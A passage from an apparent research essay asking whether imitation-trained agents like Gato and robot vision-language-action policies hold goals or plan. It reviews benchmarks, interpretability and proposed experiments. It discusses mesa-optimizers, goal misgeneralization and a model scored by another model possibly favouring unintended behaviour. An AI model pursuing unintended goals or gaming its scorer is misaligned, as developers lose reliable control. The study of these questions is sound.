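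In another experiment, more relevant to goals, they tested π0.5 on tasks where the scene alone doesn't determine what to do. It succeeded 90% of the time with the correct instruction and 6% with an empty one. They then kept the instruction empty but inserted activations from a successful run into the part of the model that processes images and text. Success rose to 80%, in a test of 50 episodes. The model's choice of task therefore seems to depend on activations that researchers can move from one run to another. Those activations might describe the outcome to achieve, but a label for a familiar task would have the same effect. Researchers could distinguish the two by changing the scene so that the usual movement no longer produces the outcome, then checking whether the robot finds another way.

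Smaller interventions have not resolved this. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) changed individual features in robot policies, in simulation and on a real robot. The changes altered the robot's motion, but the paper concludes that these interventions could not cleanly isolate the variables that cause behavior. None of these studies shows that a robot policy trained by imitation compares the consequences of several possible actions.

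Language models provide some evidence that Gato's kind of loss can produce a form of planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) studied models on artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text. How far ahead a model prepared its output depended on the task. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they did not end up using, as one would expect if they considered alternatives. This does not show that they evaluated where those alternatives would lead.

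Other work suggests that predicting one token at a time is a poor way to teach planning. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) argues that a network trained to predict several tokens ahead can learn to reason backward from the goal, and that in the setting it analyzes, next-token training cannot find the same solution. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trained transformers to process possible later tokens before committing to the next one, and accuracy on 9-by-9 Sudoku puzzles rose from 15% to 35%. Gato was trained with neither method. Many current robot policies do predict several actions at once, which might lead them to plan further ahead than Gato, but a short series of motor commands covers much less of a task than a plan for finishing it.

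### Learning from reward in context

A network could also pursue reward by learning in context while it runs. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published Algorithm Distillation, a method that uses imitation to train a network to learn this way.

Their transformer trained offline on the learning histories of reinforcement-learning agents. Each history covered many episodes of one task, in order, from the agent's early failures to its later successes. The loss is ordinary behavioral cloning,

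$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta\left(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t\right),$$

where *o*, *a* and *r* are observations, actions and rewards. The only unusual feature is that the input reaches back across earlier episodes and includes their rewards. To predict what a learning agent does next, the network has to predict its improvement. When the researchers gave the trained network new tasks, its return rose from one episode to the next although its weights did not change.

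The network sometimes improved in fewer episodes than the algorithm that had produced its data. Imitation can produce this speedup if the training histories skip episodes. If developers keep only every tenth episode of a history, each episode in the data comes from an agent with ten more episodes of practice than the one before. A network that imitates the shortened history will then improve about ten times as fast, as long as its context contains enough information to support the improvement.

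The rising return in Algorithm Distillation doesn't show which procedure the network learned, so it doesn't prove that an offline imitator can contain a powerful mesa-optimizer, although some readers took it as proof. In a room where one of 100 squares gives a reward, for example, a network could wander until it finds that square and go straight back to it in later episodes. Its return would rise, although it had learned only a fixed strategy for one family of tasks. Solving new tasks rules out simple memorization of the old ones, but not a strategy of this kind. A harder test would be a task where the familiar strategy fails, for example because the rewarding square moves every time the agent finds it.

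The developers also chose to train on recordings of learning. Their result is evidence that imitating a learner can produce a learner, but not that imitating any successful agent will. Still, even the strategy in the example would respond to reward in a way that Gato doesn't. If the reward moved to a new square between runs, the network would search for it and change its route.

Gato lacked almost all the conditions that made this possible. DeepMind trained it on separate episodes rather than whole learning histories, the return filter removed most early failures, and the input contained no rewards. Some sequences began with a piece of another episode, but nothing indicated that the agent had improved between the two. The context window was also too short for a long history. JAT receives rewards as input, so it meets one more of the conditions.

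### Gradient descent inside a transformer

In other experiments, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues identified the learning procedure itself. They showed that a simplified attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent on examples in its input, and that training can produce layers that behave very similarly.

Suppose that the input contains *N* examples, each a pair of numbers *x* and *y*, and that the task is to predict *y* for a new *x*. A simple model predicts *y* = *wx* and has the squared error

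$$E(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2.$$

Starting from *w* = 0, a single step of gradient descent with step size η gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad\text{so the prediction is}\qquad \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_{\text{new}}).$$

An attention layer without its usual normalization computes the same kind of sum. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input to get a weight, then multiplies each earlier output by its weight and adds the results. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, the step gives *w* = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2. The prediction for *x* = 3 is therefore 6, which is correct, even though the transformer's own weights have not changed.

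In a forum discussion of this result, one side argued that a transformer that runs gradient descent should count as a mesa-optimizer, because gradient descent is an optimization algorithm. The other side objected that the layer only computes a particular formula, which happens to be the gradient step for squared error. The layer has no separate representation of an objective that someone could change to make it minimize a different kind of error. The objection is persuasive under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but the result still weakens the claim that transformers are unlikely to learn any internal optimization procedure.

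The participants largely agreed that the procedure improves how well a formula fits the examples in the input, but doesn't evaluate what an output would cause in the world. If Gato used something similar, it might fit a demonstration more closely and better predict the next movement of the agent that produced it, without choosing movements to bring about any particular outcome. One participant predicted that someone would eventually find an optimizer inside a Decision Transformer that does choose outputs for their outcomes. The experiments on gradient descent did not find one.

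### Whether competence requires a world model

To plan, an agent needs some way to predict what its actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that agents of a certain kind must have learned this information. The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, where the agent can observe the state fully and can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent takes a goal as input. Goals may require a sequence of up to *n* steps, each a smaller goal, and for every such goal the agent π must satisfy

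$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1 - \delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi').$$

δ measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. If these conditions hold, one can reconstruct the probability that an action leads from one state to another using the agent's choices alone. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as δ shrinks and *n* grows.

In a simplified example, a lever opens a door 70% of the time. Someone asks the agent to pull it ten times and to choose beforehand between two goals, at most *k* openings or more than *k*. For *k* = 6, a competent agent chooses "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. For *k* = 7, it chooses "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. From this switch, an observer can infer that the lever works about 70% of the time, even if the agent never outputs that number. With a single pull, the observer could infer only whether the chance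 was above or below half. This is why the theorem isn't informative about agents that handle only goals of depth 1. A separate result in the paper implies that one can't recover a world model from agents that optimize only immediate outcomes.

Gato doesn't meet the conditions. Its goals come from screens or demonstrations of familiar tasks, and its operators can't ask it for an arbitrary sequence of outcomes. In many environments, it performs much worse than the agents that produced its training data. It also sees only a short stretch of a game, so it often lacks some information about the game's state. Robot policies that follow instructions can accept a wider range of goals, but Grant and colleagues cite tests in which success fell to nearly zero when the instructed task was outside the training set.

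Failing the conditions doesn't mean that Gato has no world model, because learning one could help it predict its source agents. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026), a robotics paper, observes only that predicting actions doesn't explicitly require a network to learn how its environment changes. Grant and colleagues also cite a study that used probes to find signs of a world model in OpenVLA, a robot policy.

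Meeting the conditions wouldn't establish planning either, because the theorem is about what information a policy contains, not how the policy uses it. An enormous table listing the best action for every state and goal would meet the conditions, and a researcher could reconstruct the environment's rules from it given enough time, but looking up an action would involve no prediction.

### A test that could settle planning

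A convincing experiment would train two transformers with the same architecture on the same Sokoban puzzles, one by reinforcement learning and the other only by imitating recordings. If the researchers' methods found planning in the reward-trained model, that would be some evidence that the methods work on this architecture. A failure to find planning in the imitator would then be much stronger evidence against planning than the failed probes in Craftax are.

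A probe of the imitator's activations should predict later pushes better than a probe that sees only the board. Researchers would then edit the activations to change the predicted result of one candidate plan, for instance so that its third push appears to trap a box. If the network switched to a plan that avoided the trap, even in layouts unlike its training data, its choice would depend on predicted consequences. To test whether it also represents a goal, they could change which square the activations mark as the target. An optimizer should find a workable route to the new square, even one that no source agent had taken. A network that could only select among familiar routes would fail when none of them led there.

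To test whether a network learns toward reward while it runs, researchers could give it two histories that contain the same observations and actions but assign the rewards to different actions. A network that learns from reward should favor the rewarded actions in each case, including actions that its source agents rarely chose. Gato's input doesn't include rewards, so the two histories would be identical as inputs, and Gato would choose its next action with the same probabilities after both.

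## Whether the agent keeps to a goal when the situation changes

Suppose a robot has learned from recordings to fetch a cup, and every recorded trip goes through the left of two doorways. If someone closes the left door, a robot that is trying to reach the cup should go through the right one, while a robot that only copies the recorded movements will drive into the closed door. Both behave the same while the left door is open, so telling them apart requires testing them out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those in the training data.

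The robot might get the cup through the other doorway, which would mean it kept the intended goal. It might competently fetch something else, such as a plate. Or it might lose its competence and stay at the door. Only the first two outcomes suggest that the robot has a goal. Staying at the door is weaker evidence against a goal than it seems, because the robot could be trying to reach the cup but lack the skill to use the other doorway. Getting the cup doesn't prove that the robot plans, since a simple rule for steering toward cups might be enough.

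### Gato on new tasks

Reed and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on four held-out tasks. Earlier training on related data helped most, except in the game Boxing, where no earlier training helped. Earlier training on other DM Lab tasks was enough to bring the model close to the maximum reward of 19 on a DM Lab apple-collecting task. Earlier training on only text and images made it harder for the model to learn an assembly task with a simulated arm.

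These results are about skills, because fine-tuning provides demonstrations of the new task and the network can succeed by copying them. Earlier training helps if it has already taught the network to process similar images or move a similar body. Evidence of a goal would have to come from the agent's behavior before fine-tuning, when the situation has changed but the weights have not.

The team came closest to such a test when they tried prompts alone. In early evaluations on new environments, Gato did not perform significantly better with a demonstration than without one. If Gato could infer the source agent's goal from a demonstration and then pursue it, the demonstration should have helped.

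But the prompts may have contained too little information. The dataset figures for block stacking imply about 156 tokens per timestep, so a prompt of 1,024 tokens would cover six or seven of an episode's 400 timesteps, or about a third of a second. By default the prompt comes from the start of the demonstration, so it would show the arm starting to move but not the finished stack, and even a person couldn't infer a new task from that.

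The stacking data Gato was first trained on only showed a red block going onto a blue one. Gato did much better at stacking blue on green after fine-tuning on new demonstrations. The team recorded 500 of these in 2 hours and 45 minutes by guiding the real arm with a 3D mouse, and added some simulated ones. The fine-tuned Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded in 1 of 200 episodes (0.5%).

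The new network consistently moved toward the blue block and occasionally put it on the green one, but almost never made a stable stack. The demonstrations had taught it which block to approach but not how to stack it stably, a skill Gato seems to have largely learned earlier from stacking red on blue. Gato got the new objective from demonstrations that changed its weights, so the experiment is good evidence that its skills are reusable but only weak evidence about its goals.

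Reed and colleagues give a success rate only for the full set of 500 demonstrations. Testing smaller sets to find how few could redirect Gato would have been more informative, because a handful might have been enough if its weights stored the objective separately from the skill.

Gato's success with unfamiliar block shapes is better evidence that it can keep to a goal, though the change was small. The blocks also started each episode in random positions, so Gato had to find them in the camera images and could not succeed by repeating a fixed sequence of movements.

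### How an imitator can switch tasks by itself

An imitator's apparent goal can also change when nothing around it has changed, through the self-delusion that Gato's designers tried to prevent with prompts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. A network trained on recordings of the expert doesn't know where the prize is, so it opens each box with 50% probability. Because the opened box contained the prize in every recording, the network predicts a prize with certainty once it has chosen a box, although the real chance is still 50%.

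The expert's choice revealed where the prize was, but the network's own choice was random and reveals nothing. Let θ be the unknown task, *a* a past action and *o* what the network observed afterwards. An ordinary sequence predictor uses

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

which is correct if the expert chose the action. If the network chose it, the correct formula is

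$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The notation do(*a*) marks an action the agent itself produced. The formula treats the action's effects as evidence, but not the fact that the action occurred.

Suppose that a robot's recordings cover two equally common tasks, putting a cup on the left shelf and putting it on the right shelf. At each step, the source agent moves toward the correct shelf 80% of the time. The operator wants the cup on the left shelf but gives the robot no prompt. By chance, its first two movements are to the right. A predictor that treats them as the source agent's movements now gives the right shelf a probability of

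$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 94\%,$$

although it has learned nothing about the task, and the correct figure is still 50%. Further movements to the right become more likely, and each of them strengthens the error.

Useful evidence may then arrive too late. Suppose the camera shows a gap on the left shelf, which is three times as likely if the cup belongs there as if it belongs on the right. A predictor that doesn't treat its own movements as evidence lowers the probability of the right shelf to 25%, while the self-deluded predictor lowers it only to 84%.

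A demonstration helps because its actions come from a source agent that knew the task. If the demonstration is 99 times as likely to come from the left-shelf task, the predictor starts 99% confident in that task. After the same two mistaken movements, it is still 86% confident and will probably correct its course, but four mistaken movements in a row would reduce its confidence to 28%.

Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem is limited where the observations reveal the task, as the screen does in Pong. Another remedy is to let the network act during training while an expert provides the correct action at each step, so it learns not to treat its own actions as evidence. Reed and colleagues left this for future work. It can't be done with a fixed set of recordings, because they don't include an expert's response to the network's own mistakes.

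Self-delusion makes it harder to test for goals, because a self-deluded robot that neatly puts the cup on the wrong shelf looks like a robot with a different goal. Researchers can tell the two apart by repeating the run without a prompt. The self-deluded robot in the example would end up at each shelf about half the time, while a robot with a stable goal of filling one particular shelf would go there nearly every time.

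### Robots when the objects move

There is much more evidence about today's vision-language-action models, which control robots based on an image and an instruction. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by changes in position too small to notice. When the team moved objects farther, models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time failed almost completely. The best result was a 38% success rate for π0.5 on one group of tasks, where two other models scored zero.

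Some of the failures closely resemble copying. When soup replaced the salad dressing, a model picked up the soup. When the bottle was removed, it closed its gripper on empty air. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. Zhou and colleagues interpret these failures as memorization. The meaningless instruction is the weakest evidence for this, since an agent with goals might also do the usual task if it received no usable request. Closing the gripper on empty air is much harder to reconcile with a goal of moving the bottle.

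Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for three of them.

| Model | No change | Arm starts in a different pose | Camera changed | Objects moved or added | Instruction rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% | 59.7% | 77.1% | 81.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 70.4% | 61.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 50.3% | 4.3% | 34.3% | 71.8% |

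A new starting pose for the arm is the change most like blocking an agent's usual route to a goal. The objects and the instruction stay the same, and the robot only has to do the task from a different position. π0 almost always failed from new starting poses. Changing the camera is less informative about goals because it may simply prevent the model from locating anything.

The fairly good scores with rewritten instructions were misleading. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

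A model that fetches the soup when asked for tomato sauce could be competently pursuing the wrong goal, or it could be repeating a movement to the place where the soup has always been. As long as the soup stays there, the behavior would look the same either way. To distinguish the two explanations, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six models in scenes where the requested object had swapped places with another, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the models went almost exclusively to the requested object's old place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 episodes.

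The team also kept the scene the same and requested a different object in it. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, still went to the location from the scene's original task. π0.5 and two related models responded to the new request, but they mostly went to where the requested object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else. The instruction therefore determined where these last three models went, but it didn't reliably give them the goal of getting the object.

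π0.5 turned out to contain both a habit and something better. Its internal attention for the object's name shifted to the object's new position, even though the arm usually went to the old one. The instruction can affect the arm's movements directly, or by way of the image, where the model matches the object's name to what the camera shows. Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway separately in 200 episodes with moved objects, using a stricter count in which the unmodified model reached the object 29 times. Blocking the pathway through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct pathway raised it to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct pathway made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes.

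So the network can guide the arm to a named object in a new place, but a learned association between words and places usually overrides this ability. The team raised π0.5's rate of reaching moved objects from 22.0% to 52.6% on a larger set of tests by strengthening the ability's influence and suppressing the association's, without further training. This is the best evidence so far that a policy trained largely by imitation can contain something more flexible than a stored movement. It is not evidence of planning, since moving toward an object in view doesn't require comparing routes.

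Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen considerably since 2025. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8% for its own model, 2.1 points above π0.5, and 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose. *APT* (2026) reports 80.1% on the part that moves and adds objects. These figures need not conflict with π0.5's poor results on moved objects, because the tests differ. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) explains that LIBERO-Plus shifts the target and adds distracting objects, whereas the position test in LIBERO-PRO swaps objects. After a swap, a robot that goes to the old place finds another object there to pick up, so the test shows whether it follows habit or the instruction.

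An object can also require a different movement without changing position. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made containers heavier, as if they were full, and signaled the change in the instruction or the image. One mug went from 16.5 to 186.1 grams. The models succeeded less often with the heavier objects. Three of the six lifted them much as before. The other three changed their movements in response to the new wording or appearance rather than the weight, and none lifted heavier objects more slowly, as people do. The models were trained on each object at only one weight, so the failure may reflect a lack of skill more than the lack of a goal.

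The training data explains much of this behavior. If the soup is always in the same place, "go to the soup" and "go to this place" fit the recordings equally well, and behavioral cloning doesn't favor the first over the second. Gato's stacking data did distinguish between objects and places, because the blocks' positions changed. The LIBERO failures are therefore strong evidence that imitation can produce habits tied to places, but not that it necessarily does.

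### Separating goals from ability

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer robot benchmark, partly corrects for differences in ability by comparing each policy with its own performance in unchanged scenes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, go further and define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses the abilities it has toward a given goal:

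$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

Here 𝔼[*R*] is the average return, π is the system under test, and "full use" is the best policy available to a system with the same abilities. This measure doesn't lower a system's score for being weak, unlike the measure based on how well a goal predicts behavior.

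In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that contain random errors. If random pairs of blocks average 15 centimeters, the model averages 16.5, and it could average 17 by measuring as carefully as it can, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. The researchers estimated the average the model could reach by giving it the measuring job alone and then simulating how well it could choose blocks with that accuracy.

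All the tested models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger job. Most didn't use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, including in a task where 20% of actions failed at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared. In another test, a tower fell once it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, the models that rebuilt more mostly had higher scores on other tasks. This consistency makes it more plausible that the score measures a stable property.

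The method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small job. It also tests only the goal in the prompt, so a model could score poorly because its training favored short answers. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and most were trained with more than imitation, so the results are not direct evidence about Gato. The useful part is the correction for ability, which can be applied roughly to π0.5. The adjusted sampling showed that the same weights could support a rate of at least 52.6% for reaching moved objects, so the corrected score is at most 22.0/52.6 ≈ 0.42, assuming random movements almost never reach them.

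Language models can be much better at keeping to a goal when the situation changes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, on reaching a goal square in grid worlds. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

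The model was still drawn to useless keys. With the door removed, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short, it tended to take the one with a key on it. This would make sense if it had learned to associate keys with progress. The model seems to reach its goal reliably but to have habits that sometimes interfere. π0.5 seems similar, but is less successful.

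### Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Most research on it concerns agents trained with reward. In one hypothetical example, an agent learns to seek red things because every door in training was red. Brown and Young (2026) studied real agents in a similar setting in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

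Researchers trained small networks to reach an object of a particular shape and color, such as a red cross, in a maze that changed every episode. They then trained many of the networks on a second target. This gave 108 agents, each with a different training history. They tested every agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 episodes. Some of the objects had a color or shape that never appeared in training.

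Nothing in training had determined how an agent should choose between two such objects. To see whether its choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent, so that

$$P(\text{A before B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Two objects with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an object that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen over it. No such scores could fit an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs the researchers left out when fitting them.

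The agent's preferences depended more on shape than on color, and it kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as the color red, the agent learned to value that feature more and the new target's other feature less. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the agent's final preferences. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history.

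This is much more like having a goal than closing a gripper on empty air is. But a network with a strong tendency to move toward crosses would also choose consistently, so consistent choices don't prove search. The agents were also small and the mazes simple.

These experiments can't establish that reward produces goals while imitation produces habits, because the difference in behavior might come from the variety of the training scenes instead. The maze agents had a new maze in every episode, so memorized routes were useless, while the robot models trained with objects in nearly fixed places.

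An imitator could also end up with a different goal than the agent it copies. If that agent sought crosses of any color but the recordings showed it reaching only red crosses, the imitator might learn to seek red things instead.

### A test for imitators

A decisive experiment would use a scripted source agent in mazes where a blue corridor and a yellow corridor both lead to a room containing a cup and a ball. The script always takes the blue corridor when told to fetch the cup and the yellow one when told to fetch the ball. If its corridor were blocked, it would keep walking into the obstacle rather than look for another way. The layout changes from episode to episode, but no recorded episode includes a blocked corridor.

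After training a network on these recordings, researchers would ask it for the cup and block the blue corridor. The yellow entrance should lie in the opposite direction from the cup, so that a network that only steers toward the cup would fail. A network that only copies the script would stay at the obstacle. A network with the goal of getting the cup would turn around, take the yellow corridor and pick up the cup, which the agent in the recordings would never do.

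The agent might also take the yellow corridor and pick up the ball. Self-delusion could cause this, because in the recordings, moving down the yellow corridor is evidence that the task is to fetch the ball. Keeping the instruction in the input throughout would reduce this risk, and repeated runs would show how consistent the choice was.

If the network stayed at the obstacle, researchers would need to check its abilities before concluding that it had no goal. They could start it partway down the yellow corridor and give it the same request. If it reached the cup from there but never turned toward the yellow corridor from the blocked one, it would have the walking skill but fail to use it.

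Researchers should train a second network of the same design on reward in the same mazes, and repeat the experiment with the maze layout fixed during training. If the imitator got the cup only after training on varied layouts, that variety would explain much of the contrast between the LIBERO robots and the maze agents. If it stayed at the obstacle even after varied training, while the reward-trained network found the other route, the contrast would more likely come from the difference between training by imitation and training on reward.

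## What follows for agents built or trained differently

The proposed maze experiment changes one thing at a time, but real agents usually differ in several ways at once. Labels such as "transformer agent", "offline agent" and "imitator" obscure this. An agent's behavior depends on its type of network, its training signal, the source of its data, and the loop in which the network runs. Gato combined a transformer, a cloning loss, recordings of other agents, and a loop that carries out each sampled action. Changes to some of these features affect the case for goal pursuit much more than others.

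In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) give a definition that applies to all these designs. A policy plans toward internally represented goals if it represents outcomes it could influence and predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions it predicts will lead to some favored set of outcomes. A program with separate parts for predicting and scoring can meet this definition, and so can a single network that learned to do both. Ngo and colleagues leave open whether supervised learning alone could produce such a network.

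### The type of network

The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and others, show that architecture may matter little. Dreamer 3 uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next, while Dreamer 4 uses a transformer. Both learn a model of their environment and train a policy to collect reward inside that model. If this training is a reason to think that Dreamer 3 pursues reward, it is the same reason to think that Dreamer 4 does.

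Architecture can still make planning easier or harder to learn, for example by allowing more steps of computation before each action. But training won't necessarily produce a search just because the architecture has room for one.

Diffusion models differ more from Gato because they can generate a whole trajectory at once. During training, a program adds random noise to recorded sequences of states and actions, and the network learns to remove it. At run time, the program starts from pure noise and removes it over several passes until a plausible sequence remains. The agent carries out the beginning of the sequence and then usually generates a new one. Diffuser, published in 2022, is an early planner of this kind.

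The network generates all parts of the sequence together, so a late state can influence an early action. If the program fixes the last state at a chosen destination, the network fills in a route. Without further guidance, the network only produces sequences that resemble the recordings and fit the fixed states, although this looks like planning.

Designers can add an objective by steering each pass toward sequences with a high predicted return. Ideally, a trajectory ξ then appears with probability

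$$\tilde p(\xi) \;\propto\; p(\xi)\,e^{J(\xi)},$$

where *p* is its probability under plain imitation and *J* is its return. The appendix of *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a forum post, points out that reinforcement learning leads to the same distribution if it penalizes departures from the imitated behavior in the right way. An imitator with such a guide can therefore match a reward-trained agent, and the objective is in the code, where anyone can read it.

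The match breaks down when outcomes depend on luck. In the earlier example with a safe action and a gamble, the formula fails in the same way as Lee and colleagues' sampling rule. Nearly every guided plan includes a winning gamble, although the agent can't control whether the gamble wins. So a system can optimize an explicit objective and still be bad at achieving it.

### The training signal

Dreamer 4 offers the best comparison between imitation and reward because it uses the same transformer and recordings for both. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) used 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. The network first learned to predict how the video continues after each action. It then learned to predict rewards, which the team derived from events already marked in the data, and the players' actions, so the policy at that stage was a behavioral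 clone.

Next, the clone practiced in imagination. Starting from recorded scenes, the transformer generated what would happen as the policy acted. The team froze the transformer and adjusted only the small networks that output actions and estimate future reward. Let *A* be the amount by which an imagined outcome exceeded that estimate. Training reduced

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{A<0}\big[\ln \pi(a \mid s)\big] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{A\ge 0}\big[\ln \pi(a \mid s)\big] \;+\; 0.3\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}})\big].$$

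This makes an action more likely if it turned out at least as well as expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The last term keeps the policy close to the clone.

Training in imagination made the policy more successful and faster than the clone it started from, and the success rate improved most on the hardest items. The agent never acted in the real game during training, so new data can't explain the improvement. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, the finished agent made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, compared with 11% for a clone based on Gemma 3, a general image-and-text model from Google. Part of that gap comes from the world model, because a clone that started from it also did better than the Gemma 3 clone.

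Dreamer 4 also obtained diamonds in 0.7% of episodes (about seven), which Hafner and colleagues describe as a first for an agent trained only on offline data. The researchers gave the agent a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks leading to the diamond, so it did not have to work out the order for itself. This limits what the result shows about long-term planning, even though an experienced player needs around 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to get a diamond.

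Dreamer imagines futures only during training, and its trained policy outputs actions directly, although people often contrast it with Gato as a planner. The agent in *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026), which builds on Dreamer 3, likewise compares several kinds of action inside the world model during training but acts with a single forward pass. By Millidge's distinction, both policies are amortized. An optimizer in the code trained them, but whether they search when they act is as open a question as it is for Gato. The case for calling their behavior goal-directed is stronger than it is for Gato, because their training favored actions for their consequences.

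### The source of the data

An imitator that practices can learn from the situations its own mistakes lead to, which other agents' recordings may not include. DeepMind's RoboCat, a 2023 successor to Gato for robot arms, was trained this way. Researchers fine-tuned it on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task, let the fine-tuned copy practice, and added recordings of that practice to the training data for the next version, which still learned by imitation.

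Later systems usually add both new data and reward, which makes their effects hard to separate. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent for 3D games, built on a small Gemini model. Its developers first fine-tuned the model by supervised learning, mostly on human play. In an unfamiliar world, one Gemini model can then set tasks for SIMA 2 to attempt, and another Gemini model scores the attempts. The SIMA team reports that the agent learned new skills this way. This training favors behavior that the scoring model rates highly, which may differ from the behavior the task requires.

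Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, report large gains on real robots. Their model, from Physical Intelligence, first learns from demonstrations and then practices tasks such as making espresso. People mark each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A separate network learns a value *V*, which for successful attempts is minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of a stretch of *N* actions is

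$$A = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

with a reward *r* of −1 per step and a large penalty for failure. Suppose that the network estimates 400 remaining steps and, 50 steps later, 330. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot made faster progress than expected. If the second estimate were 370, the advantage would be −20.

The policy then trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with each action's advantage labeled in text as "positive" or "negative". At run time, the operators set the label to "positive". Because *V* averages over many attempts, the label depends less on luck than the return of a single episode does, although a lucky event within the 50 steps can still make the label positive.

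The loss still measures how closely the network reproduces recorded actions, as Gato's did, so the loss alone doesn't show the influence of reward. But *ExToken* (2026), another paper on robot training, calls the method offline reinforcement learning because reward determines the labels.

The full method more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour for espresso and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. These are the company's own measurements, and they reflect the combined effect of practice, human corrections and reward labels. The model had also used reward labels before it began to practice, so the gains can't be used to measure the effect of moving from pure imitation to training with reward.

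Filtering or averaging demonstrations can produce a clone that outperforms its sources. Amin and colleagues therefore go too far, as a general rule, when they write that imitation can at best match its demonstrations. So does *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), which describes a later robot model and treats demonstration quality as an inherent limit. But practice can show a robot how to recover from mistakes that only it makes, which filtering and averaging cannot do. The GigaBrain-0.5M policy also receives predictions of future states and their value, so it has information about consequences when it chooses an action.

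Faster laundry folding is still weak evidence of a goal, because reward makes the movements that led to a folded shirt more likely whether or not the network represents a folded shirt as the outcome to aim for. To distinguish a goal from a better habit, researchers would need to block the usual way of reaching the outcome and see whether the agent finds another.

### The loop that runs the network

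MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is the clearest case of an agent with planning built in. Before each move, its program uses a learned model to build a tree of possible continuations. In simplified form, a continuation of *k* moves gets the score

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{\,i-1}\,\hat r_i + \gamma^k\,\hat v,$$

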